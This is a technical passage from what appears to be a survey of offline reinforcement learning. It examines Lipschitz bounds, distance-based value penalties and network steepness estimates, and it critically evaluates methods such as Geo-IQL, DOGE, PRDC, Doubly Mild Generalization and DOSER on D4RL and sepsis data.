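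In a separate test on the same dataset, they compared value estimates with returns from actual runs, averaged over ten random starting states. Adding the distance term to the policy's training greatly reduced the overestimation. This supports staying close to the data, but an average over ten states can't show whether more distant pairs have larger errors. Wanjari hypothesizes that distance can stand in for uncertainty about the value, but the tests of this hypothesis measure task scores and agreement with clinicians, not errors in the Q-function.

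Le Lan and colleagues measured the errors in 100 randomly generated environments with 200 states and five actions each. They revealed the true $Q^*$ at some of the states and, for each of several metrics, copied it to each remaining state from the nearest revealed one. As expected, a metric based on differences in $Q^*$ itself did very well. The bisimulation metric gave larger errors than both that metric and one built from the values of 50 sampled policies. With a variant of bisimulation that lets different actions match each other, and so does not make $Q^*$ continuous, the error fell only in proportion to the number of states left to guess, so the nearest neighbour did not help predict $Q^*$. They computed all these metrics from a complete model of the environment, which an offline learner does not have.

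In a simulator, one can test a learned Q-function directly. One can run the policy from state-action pairs at many distances from the data, including actions the policy would not choose, measure the returns, and compare the network's errors with the distances. The rank correlation between error and distance would show whether more distant pairs tend to have larger errors. For a lower bound, the largest overestimate per unit of distance is more useful, because $\lambda$ must be at least that large to cover the pairs tested.

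## Estimating and limiting the Lipschitz constants

Even after we choose a metric, the penalty weight depends on $L^*$ and $\hat L$, which are uncertain for different reasons. The learned network's parameters, which we know, determine $\hat L$, but it is hard to compute. $L^*$ is uncertain because it depends on the true values at state-action pairs outside the dataset.

### Why data cannot confirm a value of L*

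Exact measurements of a function can show that an assumed Lipschitz constant is too small, but they cannot confirm that it is large enough, because the function could be steeper between the measured points.

Offline data contain rewards and next states instead of true values, but Tang and colleagues prove that the same limitation applies. Suppose that two different functions satisfy the Bellman equation for a policy $\pi$ at every recorded pair. The rewards cancel in their difference $G$, which leaves

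$$G(x_i)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(x'_i)\big],$$

where $x'_i$ is the next state with the policy's action there. We can therefore add any multiple of $G$ to $Q^\pi$ and still match every recorded transition. $G$ cannot be constant, since only zero equals $\gamma$ times itself, so a large enough multiple makes the sum as steep as we like.

For example, the earlier dataset has one transition, from state 0 to state 0.05 with reward 0. The function $G(s)=0.99+0.2s$ equals 0.99 at 0 and 1 at 0.05, so it meets the condition $G(0)=\gamma G(0.05)$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Adding $1{,}000\,G$ to the true value function changes its slope from −5 to 195, and the sum fits the data equally well. A known limit on the size of the values would exclude this sum, but it would not exclude adding a bump of height 1 and width 0.001 halfway between the two states, which has a slope of 2,000. Each such function is also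 the true value function of some environment that agrees with the data, because we are free to choose the rewards at unrecorded pairs.

### Estimates from observed slopes

An obvious estimate of a Lipschitz constant is the largest slope between any two recorded points. With exact data, this estimate is never too high, since the constant is at least as large as every slope. It is usually too low, because the steepest stretch of the function rarely has a recorded point at each end. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no two recorded points are closer than 0.1 metres, no observed slope can exceed 10 per metre, yet the reward might rise from 0 to 1 within a millimetre, a slope of 1,000 per metre.

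In a random environment, the estimate can instead be much too high, because noise creates steep slopes between close records, as it did with noisy labels.

The slopes of $Q^*$ are not available at all, because the dataset contains no true values. Tang and colleagues, who assume a deterministic environment, estimate the constants of the rewards and transitions instead:

$$\hat L_r=\max_{i\ne j}\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{d(x_i,x_j)},\qquad \hat L_T=\max_{i\ne j}\frac{d(s'_i,s'_j)}{d(x_i,x_j)}.$$

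They then insert both into the formula $L_r/(1-\gamma L_T)$. The result is very sensitive to the transition constant. If both true constants are 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the formula gives 100. Estimating $L_T$ as 0.95, which is 5% too low, reduces this to about 17. A single pair of records with a ratio above about 1.01 makes the denominator negative, and the formula then gives no estimate.

### A test that rejects constants that are too small

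Tang and colleagues add a test because this estimate may be too low. Their algorithm assumes a Lipschitz constant $\eta$ and computes lower and upper bounds on $Q^\pi$. Every function that has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\eta$ and satisfies the Bellman equation at the recorded pairs lies between these bounds. If the upper bound falls below the lower bound anywhere, no such function exists and $\eta$ must be too small. Checking the recorded pairs is enough, because if the bounds cross anywhere, they also cross at one of those pairs.

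Suppose two recorded pairs are 0.1 apart and each leads back to itself, with rewards of 0.01 and 0.03. At $\gamma=0.99$ their values are exactly 1 and 3, so the Lipschitz constant is at least $(3-1)/0.1=20$. With $\eta=10$, the second pair gives a lower bound of $3-10(0.1)=2$ on the first pair's value. This exceeds the first pair's upper bound of 1, so the test rejects $\eta=10$.

After a rejection, Tang and colleagues multiply $\eta$ by 1.1 and run the algorithm again. In this example, the search goes through 11, 12.1 and so on, and stops at 21.4 after eight increases. The search ends at the first value that the data do not contradict, though the true constant may be 30 or 3,000.

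In their experiments, the first estimate usually passed the test. This is weak evidence that the estimate was large enough, because a sparse dataset rules out few estimates. The dataset with one transition doesn't even rule out $\eta=0$, since a value function that is zero everywhere fits it perfectly, although the true constant is 5. Their faster version builds envelopes from random subsets of the data, which widens the intervals and so weakens the test.

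### The effect of an underestimate

If we use $L'$ in place of a larger true constant $L^*$, the supposed lower bound can exceed the true value by up to $(L^*-L')\,d$ at distance $d$. With $L^*=5$ and $L'=4$, the excess can reach 0.5 at a distance of 0.5. The bound fails only where the true value falls faster than $L'$ allows, which is where a cautious estimate matters most.

The recursion makes the failure larger. In the example with one transition, $\eta=5$ gives the correct lower bound of −24.75 at state 0, while $\eta=4$ gives

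$$\frac{-0.99\times4\times0.05}{0.01}=-19.8.$$

The result is 4.95 too high, even though the only unseen state involved is 0.05 from the data. Underestimating the constant by 20% produces an error 99 times as large as in a single step.

In practice, we can use a safety factor, but doubling $\eta$ also doubles the general limit on the interval's width. We cannot determine from the data how large the factor must be, though we sometimes can from physical knowledge. For instance, engineers who know a vehicle's equations of motion and designed the reward themselves can derive $L_r$ and $L_T$ instead of estimating them.

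### How steep is the network?

Each layer of a simple network multiplies its input by a matrix $M_k$, adds an offset and, except in the last layer, applies an activation such as ReLU. The spectral norm $\lVert M_k\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two numbers farther apart, so the network's constant is at most the product of the spectral norms:

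$$\hat L\le\prod_{k=1}^{K}\lVert M_k\rVert.$$

For example, take a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x)=3\,\text{ReLU}(3x)+4\,\text{ReLU}(-4x).$$

The input weights (3, −4) and the output weights (3, 4) both have norm 5, so the bound is 25. The actual slope is 9 for positive $x$ and −16 for negative $x$, so the Lipschitz constant is 16. The bound is too high because it allows for both hidden units being active at once.

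The exact constant depends on which hidden units can be active together. With $n$ hidden units there are up to $2^n$ combinations, each with its own slope. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proves that computing the constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so there is probably no efficient algorithm that works for all such networks.

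They also measured how loose the product bound is. They trained networks with 20 units per layer on data with two input coordinates, where a fine grid can find the steepest slope almost exactly:

| Layers | Product bound | Refined bound | Steepest slope on the grid | Steepest slope at the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
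| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 10.0 |

The product bound is 5 times too high with four layers and over 1,000 times too high with ten, partly because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. The refined bound accounts for this between each pair of neighbouring layers. In the trained network, it was lower than the product bound by a factor of less than 2. It would be about 100 times lower for five layers if these directions were random and each layer stretched only one direction strongly. For AlexNet, an early image network, the product bound is 36 million and the refined bound is about 5 million.

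The last column has the same weakness as estimates of $L^*$. Slopes measured at the data can underestimate the Lipschitz constant but never overestimate it. In the ten-layer network, the steepest slope at the data was only 59% of the steepest slope on the grid. A penalty based on the product bound is therefore valid but far too large, while one based on measured slopes may be too small.

The lower bound that starts from the nearest recorded value avoids this problem because its weight does not include $\hat L$, but a steep network can still raise the on-data error $\varepsilon$ during training.

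### Ways to limit the steepness

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. This makes the product bound 1, and multiplying the output by a positive constant changes the bound to that constant. The power method estimates the spectral norm with little compute by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. Up to the accuracy of that estimate, the limit holds everywhere, including far from the data. But it may restrict the network more than intended, because the product bound is loose. The five-layer network in the table had a product bound of 134 but an actual constant of about 7, so forcing the product down to 7 might leave a much flatter function.

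A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss wherever the function is too steep. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation*, apply it to actions only:

$$\lambda_{GP}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\lVert\nabla_a\hat Q(s,a)\rVert-1\big)^2\Big].$$

Slopes below 1 per unit of action incur no penalty. The states come from the dataset, and the actions can come from the dataset, the current policy or random sampling. The choice of action source made no significant difference in the reported tests.

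They were motivated by a failure they observed when mixing expert data with random data. Once the policy improved, it moved away from the random actions in the states that only the random data covered. The learned Q-function then became extremely steep with respect to actions, and the policy followed those slopes to further unseen actions. TD3+BC is an actor-critic method that also pulls the policy towards recorded actions. On data from Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, with 30% random data, it scored 14 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. With the gradient penalty and a second change, which weakens that pull for actions with low estimated values, it scored 104. These two scores alone do not show how much each change contributed.

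Gao and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem that bounds how fast $Q^\pi$ can change with the action. It assumes a limit $L_r$ on how fast the reward changes with the action, and a limit below 1 on how fast the next action changes with the current one. These assumptions are not enough, because an action can also change later rewards by changing the state. Suppose the earlier point, which moves by a tenth of its action ($s'=s+0.1a$), receives reward $s$ and follows a policy that always chooses 0. Neither the immediate reward nor the next action depends on the current action, so the theorem's bound is zero, but at $\gamma=0.99$ the true value changes by 9.9 per unit of action.

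The limit of 1 is therefore a tuning choice, and a suitable value depends on the scale of the rewards. In this example, the true values of the actions −1 and 1 differ by 19.8, but under the limit the learned values can differ by at most 2. The penalty also applies only to sampled states and actions, and only on average, so it does not guarantee any value of $\hat L$.

Blondé and colleagues limit the steepness of a learned reward. They class gradient penalties and spectral normalisation as explicit limits, and two common regularisers, dropout and weight decay, as implicit ones. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay keeps the weights small. They discuss a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents, which found that the explicit methods were always among the best performers and the implicit ones were often about as good. However, good performance in imitation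 learning does not give us a value for $\hat L$.

Layer normalisation, a third method, shifts and rescales a hidden layer's outputs to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned scale and offset. The layer's output stays bounded however far the input lies from the data, so the network's values stay within a range set by its weights. But layer normalisation does not limit the slope of those values. If a layer's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 before normalisation, dividing by it makes small differences a hundred times larger.

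### The cost of a flatter network

A network cannot fit its targets exactly if its Lipschitz constant $\hat L$ is smaller than the steepest slope between them. Suppose two recorded pairs are 0.1 apart and their targets differ by 0.5, a slope of 5. If $\hat L=3$, the network's values at those pairs differ by at most 0.3, so it misses at least one target by 0.1 or more.

Whether the limit helps despite these misses depends on how errors accumulate in the recursion. According to the earlier bound on $\varepsilon$, a miss of $\tau$ adds $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ to the error bound, while reducing $\hat L$ lowers the term $\gamma(\hat L+L^*)\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\delta$ is the largest distance from a next pair to the data. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, going from $\hat L=5$ to $\hat L=3$ lowers the bound by 9.9, but a miss of 0.1 raises it by 10. If the same slope extended over 2 units instead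 of 0.1, the network would miss a target by at least 2, which would raise the bound by at least 200. A limit below the slope of the targets therefore helps only if the steep stretches in the data are shorter than about $2\delta$.

Limiting only the slope with respect to actions affects the fit less when most states appear with a single recorded action, because the network can then be flat across actions and still match every target. For the same reason, the data provide little information about the right slope.

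### Straight lines beyond the data

A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so a straight path away from the data eventually crosses the last boundary between pieces. Beyond that boundary, the network's output changes linearly with distance along the path. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that this linear behaviour begins soon after a path leaves the training data.

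The error can then grow in proportion to distance, as the Lipschitz bound allows. In a task with bounded rewards, the true values cannot fall forever, but after they level off, a network whose estimate rises by 2 per unit of distance still has an error that grows by 2 per unit.

For a policy that maximizes value, the direction of the slope matters most. A linear function on a box of actions has its maximum at a corner, so a network whose values rise beyond the recorded actions leads the policy to the limits of the action range. To test for this pattern, the 2025 study trained Q-functions using only recorded actions, including in the targets, and then found the action with the highest learned value in each state. The table gives the average size of these actions as a fraction of the largest possible size.

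| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions | Highest-valued actions, with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ant in a small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ant in a very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Layer normalisation made almost no difference. It limits the values far from the data, but the range of possible actions ends before that limit has much effect. The measurements are consistent with linear extrapolation, but they do not prove that the values are wrong, since full force is the best action in some control problems. Settling this would require running the full-force actions in the simulator and comparing the returns with the estimates.

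The first of two parts in the study's remedy, PARS, multiplies all rewards by a constant and uses layer normalisation. Larger targets force the network to distinguish more finely between inputs, so raising the value of a recorded action has less effect on the values of distant actions. The study demonstrates this on a cone-shaped function, $c\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$, with training data only within 0.5 of the centre. With layer normalisation, increasing $c$ from 1 to 100 made predictions outside the data much lower relative to those inside.

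In this example, however, lower estimates outside the data are not more accurate. The cone continues to rise there, so perfect linear extrapolation from the centre would give the correct values. The study's stated aim is to keep values outside the data below the best value inside, which is a goal of caution rather than accuracy. Multiplying the rewards by 100 also multiplies $L^*$ by 100, so a distance penalty on the same network would need a weight about 100 times as large.

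The second part trains the network to output the lowest possible value, $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ on the new reward scale, for impossible actions at 100 to 1,000 times the limits of the action range. This distance is meant to turn the slope downward without affecting the values of possible actions. Performance did not depend much on the exact distance. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* reports results that match or exceed those of the best earlier methods across its benchmarks.

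This does not produce a lower bound. Suppose possible actions range up to 1, but the recorded actions end at 0.5, where the learned value is 50. If the network outputs 0 from action 100 onward, a straight line from the value at 0.5 to the value at 100 falls by about 0.5 per unit, so the estimate at action 1 is only 0.25 lower than at the edge of the data. The true value could fall ten times as fast. The network's output could also rise between 0.5 and 1 and fall later.

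### A bound with a square root

Li and colleagues derive a limit on how far a learned Q-function can move away from its value at the nearest recorded pair $x_i$. With $d=\lVert x-x_i\rVert$, their Theorem 1, which motivates their offline method DOGE, states that

$$|\hat Q(x)-\hat Q(x_i)|\;\le\;C_1\Big(\sqrt{\min(\lVert x\rVert,\lVert x_i\rVert)}\,\sqrt d+2d\Big)$$

for some finite constant $C_1$. The same formula holds inside and outside the convex hull of the data. Points inside have the advantage that their distance to the data cannot exceed the dataset's diameter.

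The theorem assumes a ReLU network with one hidden layer, infinite width and an infinitely small learning rate. Under these assumptions, training is equivalent to linear regression on fixed features $\Phi(x)$, so $\hat Q(x)=\Phi(x)^\top\beta$ and only $\beta$ depends on the data. The inner products of the features form the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step at one input changes the output at another. The square root comes from Bietti and Mairal, who showed that the features change by at most the expression in brackets. The features are Hölder continuous with exponent one half but not Lipschitz continuous.

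The last step of the proof in Li and colleagues' appendix multiplies the change in features by the size of $\beta$, measured by its largest entry. This product is too small in general to bound the change in output. If both the change in features and $\beta$ are $(1,1)$, the output changes by 2, while the proof's bound is $\sqrt2\times1\approx1.4$. Using the Euclidean length of $\beta$ instead repairs the proof, and the theorem changes only in having a larger $C_1$.

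Near the data the square root is the larger term, and a purely linear penalty cannot cover it. For $C_1=1$ and inputs of norm 1, the weight needed for the network's own movement is $1/\sqrt d+2$:

| Distance $d$ | Bound on the movement | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0102 | 102 |

The square-root term dominates at distances below a quarter of the input's norm. HalfCheetah's 17 normalised state coordinates typically have a norm of about 4, so the term dominates up to a distance of about 1.

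A constant offset solves this problem, as it did for the on-data error. For any $k>0$ and inputs of norm $m$,

$$\sqrt{m\,d}\;\le\;k\,d+\frac{m}{4k}.$$

With $m=1$ and $k=5$, the penalty $7d+0.05$ is at least $\sqrt d+2d$ at every distance $d$. The change in the true function, $L^*d$, and the error $\varepsilon$ still have to be added, because the theorem concerns only the learned function.

The square root also overstates how steep any one trained network is. For a finite dataset, the solution is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one centred on each recorded pair. Each has a kink at its centre but a finite slope, so the learned function has a Lipschitz constant. $C_1$ alone does not limit that constant, which can be very large if two nearby pairs have different targets.

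Li and colleagues checked the theorem on data from Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They generated many state-action pairs inside and outside the convex hull, found the nearest recorded pair for each, and compared the network's values at the two. The largest differences grew with distance, and most pairs outside the hull had a higher limit than those inside. An ordinary Lipschitz bound would predict the same growth, so the experiment does not show whether the square root is needed. It also measured changes in the learned function rather than its error relative to the true values.

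## Deep offline methods that use distance, and their results

The lower-bound theorem subtracts a multiple of the distance from a finished value estimate. Five recent deep learning methods use distance, or something close to it, during training. Geo-IQL lowers recorded rewards. DOGE and PRDC keep the policy near the data. Doubly Mild Generalization limits how much the Bellman backup relies on unseen actions, and DOSER lowers the values of unseen actions that it predicts to be harmful. Researchers tested all five on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets from 2020, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

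### A penalty on recorded rewards

Geo-IQL, which Wanjari published in February 2026, adds a distance penalty to implicit Q-learning (IQL). Before training starts, it computes a penalty for every recorded pair:

1. It joins the normalised state and the raw action into one vector, and takes the mean distance $u$ from that vector to its 10 nearest neighbours in the dataset.
2. It sets a threshold $\tau$ at the 30% quantile of these distances. Pairs below the threshold get no penalty.
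3. It rescales the distance to $U=(u-\tau)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the median of $|u_i-\tau|$ over the dataset. A few extreme distances hardly affect a median.
4. For $U>0$, it subtracts the following amount from the recorded reward, with a weight $\lambda_0$ that the user chooses:

$$\lambda_0\Big(2-\frac{1.5}{1+U}\Big)\,U.$$

The penalty is $1.25\lambda_0$ for a pair with $U=1$ and about $16.7\lambda_0$ for one with $U=9$. A table stores the penalties, so training runs as fast as ordinary IQL.

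The rescaling is meant to make the method work across tasks with different units, but it means the penalties no longer correspond to a fixed Lipschitz constant. If all recorded pairs were ten times as far apart, $u$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$ would all grow tenfold and the penalties would stay the same, whereas a Lipschitz bound with the same constant would require penalties ten times as large.

Wanjari's theorem also applies the penalty only to unseen pairs, whereas Geo-IQL penalises only recorded ones. IQL never evaluates unseen actions during training, and its policy imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated advantages. With a perfect fit, IQL's values at recorded pairs would be at or below $Q^*$ even without a penalty, because IQL computes them assuming that later actions also come from the data. The penalty can, however, make the policy less likely to imitate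 rare actions, or recorded paths that pass through sparse regions.

This may still be useful. Wanjari tested it with five training runs on each of three "medium-replay" datasets, which contain everything a learner experienced until it reached a medium level of skill:

| Dataset | CQL | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 82.6 ± 21.1 | 80.1 ± 21.8 | 98.9 ± 5.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 45.4 ± 0.8 | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 42.5 ± 3.0 |
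| Walker2d | 78.3 ± 18.9 | 80.2 ± 17.9 | 82.1 ± 13.4 |

Only Hopper shows a sizeable gain, and five runs are too few to be sure of it. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages with unequal spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.13. If the methods were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in eight.

The IQL baseline is also weaker than in other studies. Li and colleagues list IQL at 94.7 ± 8.6 and CQL at 95.0 ± 6.4 on the same Hopper dataset. Geo-IQL's lead shrinks from 18.9 points to 4.2 when compared with that IQL score. Wanjari did not test the same penalties in shuffled order, which would have shown whether distance caused the gain.

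### Why the sepsis results say little about patients

Wanjari's second test uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The policy chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Nobody can try such a policy on patients just to evaluate it, so Wanjari compared its choices with the clinicians' recorded ones.

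| Measure | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with clinicians, last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Agreement on extreme doses | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Deviation in vasopressor dose | 0.496 | 0.572 |
| Learned value of the policy's action minus the clinician's | −0.017 | 0.014 |
| Entropy (lower means more decisive) | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Wanjari interprets the positive value difference as an improvement on the clinicians, but the values come from each method's own Q-function. A policy that always picks the action its Q-function rates highest can never score below zero on this measure, however wrong the Q-function is.

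The penalty can also create a positive difference by itself. Suppose a common dose and a rare dose are equally good for a patient, and the clinician gave the rare one. If the penalty lowers the rare dose's learned value by 0.05, a policy that prefers the common dose appears to gain 0.05, even though the patient's chances are the same with either dose.

Agreement with clinicians has a different weakness, since a policy that copied them perfectly would score 100% without improving treatment. Wanjari treats lower agreement during treatment as a sign of improvement and higher agreement at the end as a sign of safety, but neither interpretation is based on patient outcomes. If a patient died, matching the last doses does not show that those doses were right. Evidence about outcomes would have to come from survival, either measured in a trial or estimated by reweighting recorded patient histories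 and accounting for why the clinicians chose each dose.

### Average distance as a limit on the policy

DOGE, the 2022 method of Li and colleagues, uses distance to restrict the policy. It trains a network $g(s,\hat a)$ to estimate how far an action $\hat a$ is from the actions recorded in state $s$. For each recorded pair $(s,a)$, it draws random actions $\hat a$ from the whole action range and minimises

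$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat a}\Big[\big(\lVert a-\hat a\rVert-g(s,\hat a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The average of the targets minimizes squared error, so the ideal $g(s,\hat a)$ is the average distance from $\hat a$ to the actions recorded in $s$. Li and colleagues prove that this ideal $g$ is convex in the action and never smaller than the distance to the mean recorded action. They also prove that, for an action outside the convex hull of the data, the direction in which $g$ falls fastest points into the hull.

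An average distance can rank actions very differently from the nearest distance. Suppose that 90% of the recorded actions in a state are −1 and 10% are 1. Then $g$ is 0.2 at −1, 1.0 at 0 and 1.8 at 1. The action 1 is in the data and 0 is one unit from the nearest recorded action, yet $g$ is much larger at 1 than at 0. DOGE therefore discourages the action 1 because it is rare, even if it is the best action.

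The policy maximises the learned value under a limit on the average of $g$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s,\pi(s))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[g(s,\pi(s))\big]\le G.$$

$G$ is the mean of $g$ over recorded pairs, which is 0.36 in the example. A multiplier on the constraint rises during training while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. The limit applies to the average over states, so the policy may go far from the data in one state if it stays close in others. DOGE trains the Q-function without subtracting anything from $\hat Q$, as in TD3, a standard actor-critic method that uses the lower of two networks' estimates in its targets.

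Over five runs, DOGE averaged 64.1 on twelve locomotion datasets, compared with 61.3 for CQL and 59.8 for IQL. Its lead over CQL comes entirely from the medium-quality Hopper dataset, where DOGE scored 98.6 and CQL 58.5. CQL averaged slightly higher on the other eleven datasets. On medium-replay data from Hopper, DOGE did worse than both CQL and IQL, at 76.2 ± 17.7. On six AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, DOGE averaged 67.2 and IQL 64.8.

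The strongest evidence for DOGE comes from the earlier maze test, where two patches of data were missing near recorded paths. DOGE's scores stayed competitive, while those of TD3+BC, CQL and IQL dropped sharply. This supports trusting a network a short distance from its data. The limit $G$ mattered more than the other settings. Lowering it to the 30% quantile of $g$ hurt performance, but raising it as far as the 90% quantile did little harm.

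Li and colleagues also bound how far the policy falls short of optimal behaviour. The bound contains a coefficient that compares Bellman errors at the state-action pairs a policy visits with Bellman errors on the data. Their upper limit on this coefficient has in its denominator a lower bound on the Bellman error on the data, which they assume is above zero. The better the network can fit the data, the closer that lower bound must be to zero and the weaker the limit becomes.

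### The nearest record as a limit on the policy

PRDC (Ran et al., 2023) uses the nearest recorded pair instead of an average. The policy's training loss is the weighted distance $d_\beta$ to that pair, minus a multiple of the learned value. In the example with a 90%/10% split between two actions, −1 and 1 are both at distance zero, so the policy can choose the better one without a distance penalty.

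A Lipschitz argument motivates this. Suppose the behaviour policy always takes the same action $b(s)$ in a given state, that $b$ has Lipschitz constant $L_b$, and that the policy's pair $(s,\pi(s))$ is within $\varepsilon_\pi$ of some record $(\hat s,b(\hat s))$. The two states are then at most $\varepsilon_\pi/\beta$ apart, because the metric multiplies state differences by $\beta$, and the two actions are at most $\varepsilon_\pi$ apart. Between $\hat s$ and $s$ the behaviour policy's action changes by at most $L_b\varepsilon_\pi/\beta$. Hence

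$$|\hat Q(s,\pi(s))-\hat Q(s,b(s))|\;\le\;\hat L\Big(1+\frac{L_b}{\beta}\Big)\varepsilon_\pi.$$

With $\hat L=3$, $L_b=1$, $\beta=2$ and $\varepsilon_\pi=0.1$, the difference is at most 0.45. Ran and colleagues state their theorem with a looser constant, using $L_b+2$ in place of $L_b$.

In their version, they also claim more than this, because they let $b(s)$ stand for any action the behaviour policy might take in $s$. This fails when there are several such actions. If the data contain both actions −1 and 1 in every state, with learned values of 0 and 10, a policy that always chooses 1 has distance zero to the data. The theorem then implies that the two values are equal. Their own test on a line of cells has states with both actions.

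The PRDC paper argues from this bound that its method reduces overestimation. If $\hat Q$ is accurate at the behaviour policy's actions, and both the learned and the true value functions change slowly, then $\hat Q$ is also accurate at nearby actions chosen by the learned policy. This is the earlier error bound for fitted functions, and it again depends on the error on the data, which the training loss does not measure. The bound limits the size of the error but not its sign, so the estimate may still be too high.

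A further theorem bounds the loss in return using the largest distance between the optimal action and the behaviour policy's action. In the hardest version of the line task, the behaviour policy nearly always steps left although stepping right is optimal. That distance is therefore as large as possible, and the theorem does not explain why PRDC solved the task. The theorem also assumes that the probability of each next state changes smoothly with the action, but in a deterministic simulator a small change of action moves all the probability to a different next state.

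PRDC nevertheless had the best average score on 13 of 18 datasets, over five runs on each. It averaged 72.5 on the twelve locomotion datasets and 75.9 on the six AntMaze datasets, compared with 64.1 and 67.2 for DOGE. Ran and colleagues also tried pulling the policy towards the average action of the two or four nearest records. This didn't help and sometimes hurt, perhaps because some of those actions were poor.

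### Partial trust in unseen actions

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the backup use unseen actions close to the data, but only in part. Their target mixes two maxima:

$$r+\gamma\Big[w\max_{a'\text{ near the data}}\hat Q(s',a')+(1-w)\max_{a'\text{ in the data}}\hat Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The first maximum covers every action within distance $\delta$ of one recorded in the same state. At $w=0$ the method learns only from recorded actions, and at $w=1$ it gives full weight to its estimates for nearby ones.

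If those estimates are correct, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best policy that uses only recorded actions. For the opposite case, Mao and colleagues bound the damage. Let $Q_{\text{in}}$ be the value that the same number of backups would give with $w=0$. At recorded pairs,

$$Q_{\text{in}}\;\le\;\hat Q\;\le\;Q_{\text{in}}+\frac{\gamma\,w\,\hat L\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The lower limit holds because the larger set of actions includes the recorded ones. The upper limit holds because an unseen action's estimated value can exceed its recorded neighbour's by at most $\hat L\delta$. Each backup therefore adds at most $\gamma w\hat L\delta$ of new excess and carries over $\gamma$ times the old excess. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\hat L=3$, $\delta=0.1$ and $w=0.25$, the total excess is at most about 7.4, compared with 29.7 at $w=1$.

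Mixing reduces only the new error in each round, because once an error has raised the value of a recorded pair, both maxima pass it on. Mao and colleagues describe mixing as reducing the discount factor for these errors from $\gamma$ to $w\gamma$, but their own bound contradicts this, since it contains $1/(1-\gamma)$. If errors were multiplied by $w\gamma$ each round, the total in the example would be about 0.1.

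This theorem limits how far the estimate can exceed $Q_{\text{in}}$ but gives no lower bound on the true value. If $Q_{\text{in}}$ is 60, the estimate lies between 60 and 67.4, while the true optimal value could be 62 or 90. The practical algorithm penalises a statistical divergence between the policy and the better recorded actions. This penalty does not enforce $\delta$, because it puts no fixed limit on the distance of a single action.

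Doubly Mild Generalization averaged 71.7 over five runs on the twelve locomotion datasets used for DOGE and PRDC, and 73.2 on AntMaze. Mao and colleagues used IQL to supply the maximum over recorded actions in their main experiments, but their backup also improved two other methods that learn only from recorded actions. On nine locomotion datasets, adding it raised XQL's score from 80.6 to 88.1 and SQL's from 83.1 to 89.4.

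The ablations are consistent with the direction of the bound. Learned values rose as $w$ increased, and at high $w$ they diverged in several runs. Weakening the penalty on the policy also raised learned values. Moderate settings of $w and the policy penalty gave the best scores.

### Deciding which unseen actions to penalise

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) introduced DOSER, a method that tries to separate harmful unseen actions from promising ones. It detects unseen actions with a diffusion model, a network trained to recover data from noisy copies. DOSER adds noise to an action, uses the model to restore it, and measures how far the restored action is from the original. An action that resembles the data should change very little.

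This reconstruction error is related to distance but cannot replace it in a Lipschitz bound. If a state has only one recorded action, a perfect model reconstructs every action as that one, so an action's error equals its distance from the recorded action. If the recorded actions are split equally between −1 and 1, the error depends on the noise level. Under light noise, the unseen action 0 has an error near 1, while the recorded actions have errors near zero. Under heavy noise, the model reconstructs almost every action as a point near 0, so the unseen action has the smallest error. DOSER draws the noise level at random, which Wang and colleagues expect to be more robust than using a single level.

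An action counts as unseen if its error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the dataset. DOSER then predicts the next state with a learned model of the environment and applies two tests:

- A second diffusion model checks whether the predicted next state resembles the recorded states. If it does not, the action counts as harmful.
- If it does, DOSER compares its value with that of the state it expects after the best of ten actions sampled from the behaviour model. A lower value makes the action harmful, and an equal or higher value makes it beneficial.

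For harmful actions, an extra loss term pulls $\hat Q$ towards the lowest possible value, $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. For beneficial actions, it pulls $\hat Q$ towards a multiple $\eta$ of the value of the best sampled action plus the difference between the two next-state values.

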